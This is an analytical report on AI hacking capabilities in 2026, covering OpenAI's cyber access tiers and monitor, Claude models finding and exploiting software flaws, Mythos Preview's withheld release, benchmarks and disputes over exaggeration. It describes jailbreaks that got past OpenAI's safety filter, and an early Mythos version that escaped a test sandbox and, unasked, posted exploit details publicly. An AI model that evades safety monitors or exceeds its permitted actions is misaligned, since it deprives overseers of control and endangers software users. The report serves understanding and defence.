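OpenAI's rules separated harmful actions, such as stealing data from someone else's system, from risky work that could also be legitimate, such as developing complex exploits. It banned harmful actions for everyone. Anyone with an account could start doing the risky work, but they had to verify their identity to keep access if they did it often. Security researchers who needed a more capable or less restricted model could ask to join an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's monitoring system sent high-risk requests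 to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

This was a fairly loose form of restricted access that depended heavily on monitoring, since most users faced no identity check until their activity attracted attention. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 89 per cent of the answers it was supposed to catch, but 76 per cent of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Defenders therefore had good reason to identify themselves.

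Determined users could also get past the filter. Red teamers hired to attack it spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on all six forbidden requests in the test. AISI developed one in about ten hours that succeeded on 78 per cent of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI argued that it could still detect and ban people who used such methods. This argument is more convincing for methods that need many retries than for those that work immediately.

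OpenAI did not expect restrictions to work for long. It predicted that many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, would "soon" be widely available, but gave no date. It thought helping defenders would matter more in the medium term than limiting access. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

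### Twenty-two flaws in Firefox

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Anthropic told Axios that the model had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic published a more detailed test on Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, could check the results.

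*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. The model did so surprisingly often, but it might have seen some of them in training, so the team asked it to find new ones in the current version. After 20 minutes it reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. While the researchers were checking and reporting that flaw, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

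Over two weeks, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 security vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equaled almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 reports described ordinary bugs.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that AI-written bug reports often waste maintainers' time with false alarms, but Anthropic's included small test cases that let engineers reproduce each problem quickly. Some of the bugs were of a kind that Mozilla could have found by fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Others were logic errors that years of fuzzing had missed. Mozilla concluded that other widely used software probably contained many flaws that AI could now find. This evidence is much stronger than Anthropic's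 account of the spying campaign, because Mozilla had checked the bugs in its own software.

### Why weak exploits were reassuring

Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn the flaws it had found into attacks. To succeed, the model had to write an exploit that read a secret file on the target machine and copied its contents into a new file. The team made about 350 attempts with various hints and spent about $4,000. The model produced a working exploit in only two cases.

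Even those two would not have worked against an ordinary copy of Firefox. The team had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over one part of the browser. A real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get out of the sandbox.

Ben Asher and colleagues thought this gap "gives defenders the advantage". A maintainer can fix a flaw without writing an exploit, and a test case that crashes the program is often enough to find it. An attacker has to find the flaw, write a working exploit and get past the remaining protections. Opus 4.6 could therefore do much of the defender's work but only the first part of the attacker's. Mozilla released fixes for the 22 vulnerabilities on 24 February, ten days before Anthropic announced them.

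The advantage was smaller against skilled attackers, who could use a model to find flaws and then write the exploits themselves. The test also set only a lower bound on what Opus 4.6 could do, and a government could spend far more than $4,000. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), a companion post by the same team, reports that five other Claude models had failed the test completely. It calls the two successes an "early warning sign".

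Ben Asher and colleagues thought the gap was unlikely to last "very long" and urged developers to secure their software before it closed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later, and the research group Epoch AI judged it a major advance in writing exploits.

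## April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it

The public learned about Mythos Preview by accident on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the announcement. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the company's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic attributed the lapse to "human error", said its own AI tools had not caused it, and blocked access to the files after Fortune contacted the company.

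The draft existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code first.

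Anthropic had therefore planned the warning and the head start for defenders before the leak. But the draft said the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. In April the company attributed its decision to limit access "largely" to the model's hacking ability, so cost may have been another reason. As with GPT-3 in 2020, that decision is weak evidence of danger on its own, and the test results are better evidence.

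### Why Anthropic withheld the model

On 7 April Anthropic published its announcement, a technical post and a system card of more than 240 pages. The system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on general sale. In it, Anthropic wrote that the skills that made the model useful for defence "could, if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation".

No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, and the company said in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and the automation of AI research, and judged the risk of catastrophe low in each. OpenAI had set test scores in advance for its High rating in hacking, but Anthropic cited no such score when it withheld Mythos Preview, so outsiders had no stated threshold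 to check the decision against.

Anthropic's condition for ending the restriction was also loose. It wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker Opus model. Until then, its partners agreed to use Mythos Preview only for defensive security. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because defenders also need to write exploits.

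Withholding the model from the public did not remove every risk. In one safety test, Anthropic told an earlier version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. It did not reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic admitted that it had not understood how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them.

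### A forecast without a date

In the launch announcement, Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It gave no date and did not specify whether it meant that one rival company, several, or an open-weight model would have them, so it would be a long time before anyone could show the forecast to be wrong.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other leading developers were pursuing the same improvements, so they would probably get the same ability, though this gives little indication of when. Anthropic had also trained an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, to find and patch flaws, and a rival that had not done such work might need longer.

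Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up in "bug finding" in about six months, or around October 2026. Stamos warned that every ransomware gang could then find flaws and weaponize them without leaving traces for the police. Graham's forecast of six to eighteen months was about other companies' models, which might be closed. Stamos's forecast is therefore bolder, although finding flaws is the easier half of what Mythos Preview could do.

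### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic based its warning mainly on three tests of its own.

| Test | What the model received | What counted as success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Crashes in 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had found, and the part of the browser that runs JavaScript | Reading a secret file and copying it elsewhere | Instructions on which category to start from |
| Crash scale | About 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each | The worst crash, rated from tier 1 to tier 5 | None described |
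| New flaws | A program, usually with its source code, and a short request to find a vulnerability | A flaw that others could reproduce and, in some cases, a working exploit | Almost none in finding flaws, some in strengthening browser exploits |

Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits from the same set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had turned into only two, and it gained partial control of the program another 29 times. If the 181 exploits all came from the 250 tries described in the system card, 72 per cent of the tries succeeded. Opus 4.6 also did far worse than Mythos Preview when Anthropic ran it on the standardised version of the test.

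Mythos Preview's 181 successes against Firefox used only four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6, and Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version. Like the earlier test, this one left out the browser's sandbox. It measured how well a model could turn a known flaw into an attack, and Anthropic could no longer rely on models being bad at that.

Success on the test depended partly on choosing which flaw to exploit. When Anthropic removed the two flaws Mythos Preview had relied on most, Mythos Preview still scored highest, but a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, improved. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two best flaws but could not exploit them. Once they were gone, it looked further and found flaws it could use. A low score on the original test could therefore mean that a model had spent its effort on flaws it could not exploit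 and missed others that it could.

Anthropic regularly runs its models on programs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that automatically tests important open-source software. It grades the resulting crashes by severity, from tier 1, an ordinary crash, to tier 5, where an attacker can make the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and reached tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

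Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors and achieved ten complete takeovers, while they achieved none. The difference in takeovers is unlikely to be due to luck. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally likely to take over a program, the chance that Mythos Preview would achieve all ten takeovers would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰).

Ten successes in about 7,000 runs is about one in 700, so a single run against a particular program would nearly always fail. An attacker who did not mind which program they broke into could run the whole set, but would still need a way to get the harmful input to a real copy of the program, and perhaps another flaw to take over the rest of the computer.

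### The search for new flaws

For the third test, researchers placed each program in an isolated container without internet access and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the problem. The researchers ran many copies of the model and gave each one a different file to keep the copies from finding the same flaw. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. If the source code was secret, the model first reconstructed a plausible version of it from the compiled program.

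| Target | What the model achieved | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system | Found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely | Crashes only, no control |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | Found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit giving full control of certain file servers over the internet, without a login | The usual defences happened not to apply to this flaw |
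| Linux | Wrote nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, by combining two to four flaws | No successful attack from outside the machine, after several thousand scans |
| Web browsers | Found and exploited flaws in every major browser | People helped make some of the exploits more serious |
| Software that separates customers' programs in the cloud | Found a flaw that let one customer's system corrupt the host computer's memory | No working exploit |

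The searches were cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues noted that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

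Mythos Preview worked without human help in nearly all the searches, including the one that produced the FreeBSD exploit, although people chose the programs, built the software around the model and checked the results. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance. In the browser tests, Mythos Preview built the first stage of the attack alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more damaging. One of the resulting attacks could take over a visitor's operating system when they opened a web page.

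How reliable the findings are also depends on the kind of flaw. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues described were memory errors, where a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. A standard tool detects these almost perfectly. It doesn't detect logic errors, such as a login page that someone can bypass, so a person has to decide whether the program is misbehaving. The model also reported many logic errors, so its accuracy on memory errors may not apply to everything it found.

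Carlini and colleagues also tested flaws that maintainers had already fixed. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model sometimes cited published instructions for exploiting a flaw, so memory may have helped. Carlini and colleagues thought memory had not mattered much, because the model wrote equally complex exploits for new flaws. Outsiders could not check that reasoning while the exploits for new flaws were secret.

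The result matters to defenders even if memory did help. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and many computers go without the fix for weeks or months. If a model can turn a fix into an exploit within a day, those computers are in danger much sooner.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic described flaws that maintainers had fixed and withheld the details of the rest. For some of the unfixed flaws and exploits, it published only a hash.

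This rule determined which cases the public could see, and those cases were not typical. Carlini and colleagues said the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* notes that, at launch, Anthropic cited an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for only one flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

### What a hash proves

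A toy formula shows how a hash works. Suppose a company knows that a program has a flaw on line 4821 and wants to prove later that it knew this today. It squares the line number, which gives 23,242,041, and publishes only the last four digits, 2041. After the maintainers have fixed the flaw, the company reveals 4821. Anyone can then square it and see that the last four digits match.

The toy formula has two weaknesses. The company could cheat by claiming it had meant line 5179 all along, because 5179 squared is 26,822,041, which also ends in 2041. An outsider could also try every line number and quickly narrow down the answer.

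The formula Anthropic used in April, a version of a standard called SHA-3, fixes the first problem. It has about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that share one. It solves the second problem only if the document is long and hard to guess. If Anthropic had hashed only a line number, an outsider could have found it by trying every possibility, but Anthropic hashed full reports and exploit code.

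A match is not evidence of the document's quality. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files "could be empty". Even a genuine report might describe a harmless flaw, or one that someone else had already found. Garrity mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that another company had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

A company could also publish the hashes of several conflicting documents and later reveal only the one that proved right. Anthropic limited this risk by describing each document in a few words, such as "lock screen bypass on smart phone", and promising to release them all. But it published just 15 hashes in April, which cannot prove a claim about thousands of flaws even if every one checks out.

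Anthropic later built a much larger public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a full record, including the flaw's description and Claude's original severity rating, so the company cannot quietly change the rating after a maintainer disagrees with it. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, so outsiders can count the findings that it withdraws or never reveals.

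The dates in the ledger are less reliable as proof because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated or published the hash. Proving when a hash appeared requires a copy of the page that an outsider saved at the time. The ledger also uses a longer version of SHA-3 than the April post did, so its hashes cannot be compared directly with the original 15.

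### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Anthropic's secrecy about unfixed flaws follows a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to write a fix, and publishes the details later. Publishing immediately would help attackers, but never publishing would give slow maintainers little reason to hurry and might leave users unaware that they need to update.

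Anthropic explained in a progress report on 22 May that the usual compromise is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix. The 45 days give users time to install the fix. In April, Anthropic had promised to reveal each hashed document within 135 days, which is the sum of the two periods. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the first period would end on 6 July and the second on 20 August.

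Garrity found the policy hard to follow. In one place Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a fix, whichever came first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. The two rules are compatible if Anthropic publishes the basic facts first and the technical details later. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity counted ten findings that were still secret after 90 days, which made them late under the 90-day rule but possibly not under the April promise.

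A bigger gap is that the April deadline starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, not when the model finds it. Anthropic had security professionals check most of the findings before sending them to maintainers, many of whom were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written reports. A flaw waiting for that check therefore had no deadline. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws. Some of the other candidates were probably false alarms or duplicates, but anyone else who found the real flaws among them could still exploit them.

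Anthropic has since decided to shorten the deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers' models can soon find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. They also put more pressure on maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

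### "Thousands" of serious flaws

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Security professionals had reviewed 198 of its reports by then. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and a rating within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if these results held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

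If Anthropic had picked the 198 reports at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84 and 93 per cent. But the sample does not seem to have been random, since Anthropic's process was to send reviewers the most severe findings first, and these may be clearer and so easier to agree on. Reports about the same program also tend to resemble each other, so 198 reports from a few projects would provide less information than 198 from many. And if the reviewers saw the model's rating before giving their own, it may have influenced them.

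The progress report in May described a much larger check, in which outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

| Reviewers' verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often rated the flaw too severely. If reviewers had agreed exactly with 89 per cent of these ratings, they would have confirmed at least 89 per cent of the flaws as high or critical. They confirmed 62.4 per cent, which is too low to be due to chance in a random sample of 198. Either the April reports differed from the later ones, or the reviewers judged them differently.

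The claim of "thousands" still holds after this correction. By May the model had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical, and Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent rate to all of them, predicting nearly 3,900 serious ones. That again assumes the unreviewed flaws are like the reviewed ones. But even if reviewers confirmed only a fifth of the remaining 4,450, the total would be nearly 2,000, without counting flaws in companies' private code. The evidence for the claim was thin when Anthropic made it but much stronger six weeks later.

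Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate bugs of all severities. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. However, Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it poses no practical threat.

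Maintainers, who know their own software best, can also disagree with the reviewers. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, accepted only one of five reported vulnerabilities and rated its severity low.

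## April to June 2026: outside tests and the charge of exaggeration

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap ahead in finding software flaws and in writing exploits for them. Between April and June, a government institute, academics, security companies and software maintainers checked parts of that claim. Their results strongly supported the claim about exploits. The claim about finding flaws was harder to judge and drew most of the accusations of exaggeration.

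### AISI's tests

AISI first tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag puzzles. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each puzzle tests a single skill, so AISI also ran the model on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones (the 32-step attack on a company network) and Cooling Tower (the simulated industrial plant). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model.

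| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than Axios had reported earlier. Ten attempts are a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt at The Last Ones, their totals would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The three successes on Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, make luck a less likely explanation.

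According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the newer version of Mythos on 7 April, while AISI's first test had used an earlier internal version. On 13 May, the day AISI published the newer results, Schneier wrote that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos. That was true of the version AISI had tested in April, but probably not of the one the partners were using.

Neither range had defenders, so AISI is now building ranges with active defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also called for tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress in an earlier attack.

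### How fast hacking ability was growing

AISI measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, meaning that with 2.5 million tokens per task it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

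In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one, so a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes or about 94 minutes.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell how far above, because its test had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. To estimate a horizon, AISI has to see a model's success rate fall as the tasks get longer. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

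The speed-up before Mythos Preview is better established. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software engineering tests. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

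AISI's results do not explain why the two models broke the trend. General progress probably played a large part in Mythos Preview's case, because Anthropic's own index of general ability also rose unusually fast. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credited human research rather than help from AI, but withheld the details because they were commercially or scientifically sensitive. The article suggests that Anthropic may also have used more computing power for training. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend in general ability, so the jump may have come from an unusually large model rather than faster progress overall. But OpenAI had also broken AISI's hacking trend, so a rival could evidently get much of the same improvement.

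### Anthropic's exploit tests in May

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it knew of no public exploit-writing test hard enough for the model. On 22 May Cheng and colleagues reported results on two new academic tests and an updated one that Anthropic had helped develop.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | Ran its own code on 21 | No other model managed any with the same tools |
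| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and other software | 157 | Opus 4.6: 15 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold money) | $35 million | Next-best model tested: about $20 million |

ExploitBench provides the best evidence of the three. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it. A program scores each attempt on 16 steps, from the first signs of control to running any code the attacker chooses. The program replays the more advanced attacks with different memory layouts, so a model cannot pass by reusing an address that worked once. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them.

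The test also keeps V8's sandbox on. The sandbox walls off the memory used by a web page's code, and Mythos Preview got past it on over half the flaws. But even a full success gives control of only one browser tab, not the whole computer.

One of the exploits worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for that flaw depended on luck. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had once discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique, so Mythos Preview had probably not memorised it.

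The other two results need more caution. ExploitGym switched off standard security protections and used an AI model to judge whether each attempt had exploited the intended flaw. SCONE-bench scores models by money, so one or two contracts holding large sums can decide the ranking. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to break all 12 contracts. But SCONE-bench did use attacks reported after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned them in training.

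### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It merged about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index by adapting the method behind its index of general ability. In its basic form, the method gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests.

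The formula also shows why GPT-5.5 could look as good as Mythos Preview on many benchmarks. When a test is easy for both models, a large difference in ability makes almost no difference to their scores. If the slope is 1, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 point above the test's difficulty lifts its score from 50 to 73 per cent, but raising it from 3 to 4 points above lifts the score only from 95 to 98 per cent.

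Flawed questions can also make a perfect score impossible. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch that only 60 to 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities would let an attacker run code. Epoch therefore treated 65 per cent, or about 584 of the 898 tasks, as the maximum score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes were 27 per cent of that maximum, compared with 17 per cent of all tasks. Epoch found that the choice of maximum made little difference to its results, provided it was at least 50 per cent.

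Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from AISI's ranges and the three tests in the table above, and Anthropic had run those three tests itself. Although Epoch's analysis was independent, it used many scores that were not produced independently.

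Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing. Epoch found no public test of finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models. Instead, it counted the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. In finding flaws, its advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

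A test by XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking tests, helps fill this gap. Ten of its experts tried Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The model missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it also had the source code. Mythos Preview was well ahead for the same amount of text processed, but cost would matter more to an attacker or defender on a budget. XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

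### "Small models can find the same flaws"

Critics most often cited an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE uses a mix of closed and open-weight models, and that the company says this costs a fraction of what leading developers' methods cost. AISLE would have a much weaker business if only a restricted Anthropic model could do this work.

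*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, tested eight small or cheap models on the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss that costs $0.11 per million tokens, spotted the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Only the larger version of gpt-oss fully explained the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, though Kimi K2 came close. Fort argued that the system around the model matters more than the model, and that a company could use cheap models to search everywhere instead of paying for an expensive one and hoping it looks in the right place.

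But the experiment skipped much of the search. Fort gave the models the flawed function and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the kind of arithmetic error to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started with a whole program. Fort acknowledged this difference, but replied that a good system would narrow the search before using the model, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do.

A model that called all code vulnerable would also have passed Fort's original FreeBSD test. A reader named Chase Brower gave the smaller gpt-oss the repaired code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested several models three times on each version of the code. All of them found the flaw every time in the unrepaired code, but three, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, also reported it every time in the repaired code. Only the larger gpt-oss was right in every run.

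Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's method. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, Semgrep gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the relevant files and some tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. Semgrep has a commercial interest in how people search for flaws, but its result suggests Fort's hints had made the task much easier. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models in a fuller system, but did not report doing the same for OpenBSD.

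Fort's experiment therefore shows that small models can recognise some of the flaws when something else has narrowed the search. It does not show that they can write the exploits, because Fort asked the models to explain how they would attack FreeBSD but never had them build an attack. None thought of Mythos Preview's solution to one obstacle, which was to split the attack code across 15 separate requests. Fort stated most of these limits and published the transcripts, but many people who cited the experiment did not take the limits into account.

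### What curl's maintainers found

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, based his criticism on a real search of a whole program. He had been promised access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. The model examined 178,000 lines of code, according to SecurityWeek, and reported five vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team rejected four of them. One was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour already described in curl's documentation. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms.

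In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier tools. He sells support for curl and has an interest in its reputation for security, but he had no rival scanner to sell.

Anthropic's defenders reply that curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already searched it, and it offers attackers fewer ways in than a browser does. A good tool can find more in a program with many undiscovered flaws. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview.

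But Fort pointed out in a comment on the essay that AISLE scanned curl after Stenberg's team had fixed the flaw from the Mythos report, and found six more that the project confirmed. Fort treats this as evidence that AISLE is better at finding flaws, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* claims that the company matches and sometimes beats Mythos. The comparison is not quite fair, since AISLE had been working on curl since mid-2025 and knew it well. Still, AISLE's results show that Mythos Preview missed real flaws that a system built from widely available models could find.

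Anthropic did better with curl later in the year. On 15 September an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanning service reported a flaw that could let a malicious server take control of a computer uploading data to it. The curl team rated it high-severity, only the third such flaw it had announced since 2021, but thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult. In November the same service reported 45 more vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all low-severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not seem to have said which model the service uses, so these results cannot settle the argument about Mythos Preview. They suggest, however, that Anthropic's models still tend to misclassify ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

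### Was the warning marketing?

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Schneier, like Stenberg, called Mythos marketing hype, in a video that relied mainly on AISLE's experiment. The essay also reports a later discovery that Schneier apparently advises AISLE. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it means the experiment's best-known endorsement was not independent of AISLE.

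The charge of exaggeration has to rest on what the model can do, and outside tests mostly supported Anthropic's claims about exploits. A warning can be true and still be good marketing. Saying that a product is dangerously good advertises it, as people had complained about GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic also gained influence by choosing which companies and governments could use the model.

AI executives were also giving such warnings before they had much to sell. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In 2023 he and Amodei both signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. This is some evidence that they sincerely believed the warnings, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular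 model is dangerous. Altman's company and Anthropic also now compete for customers who want the most capable AI.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

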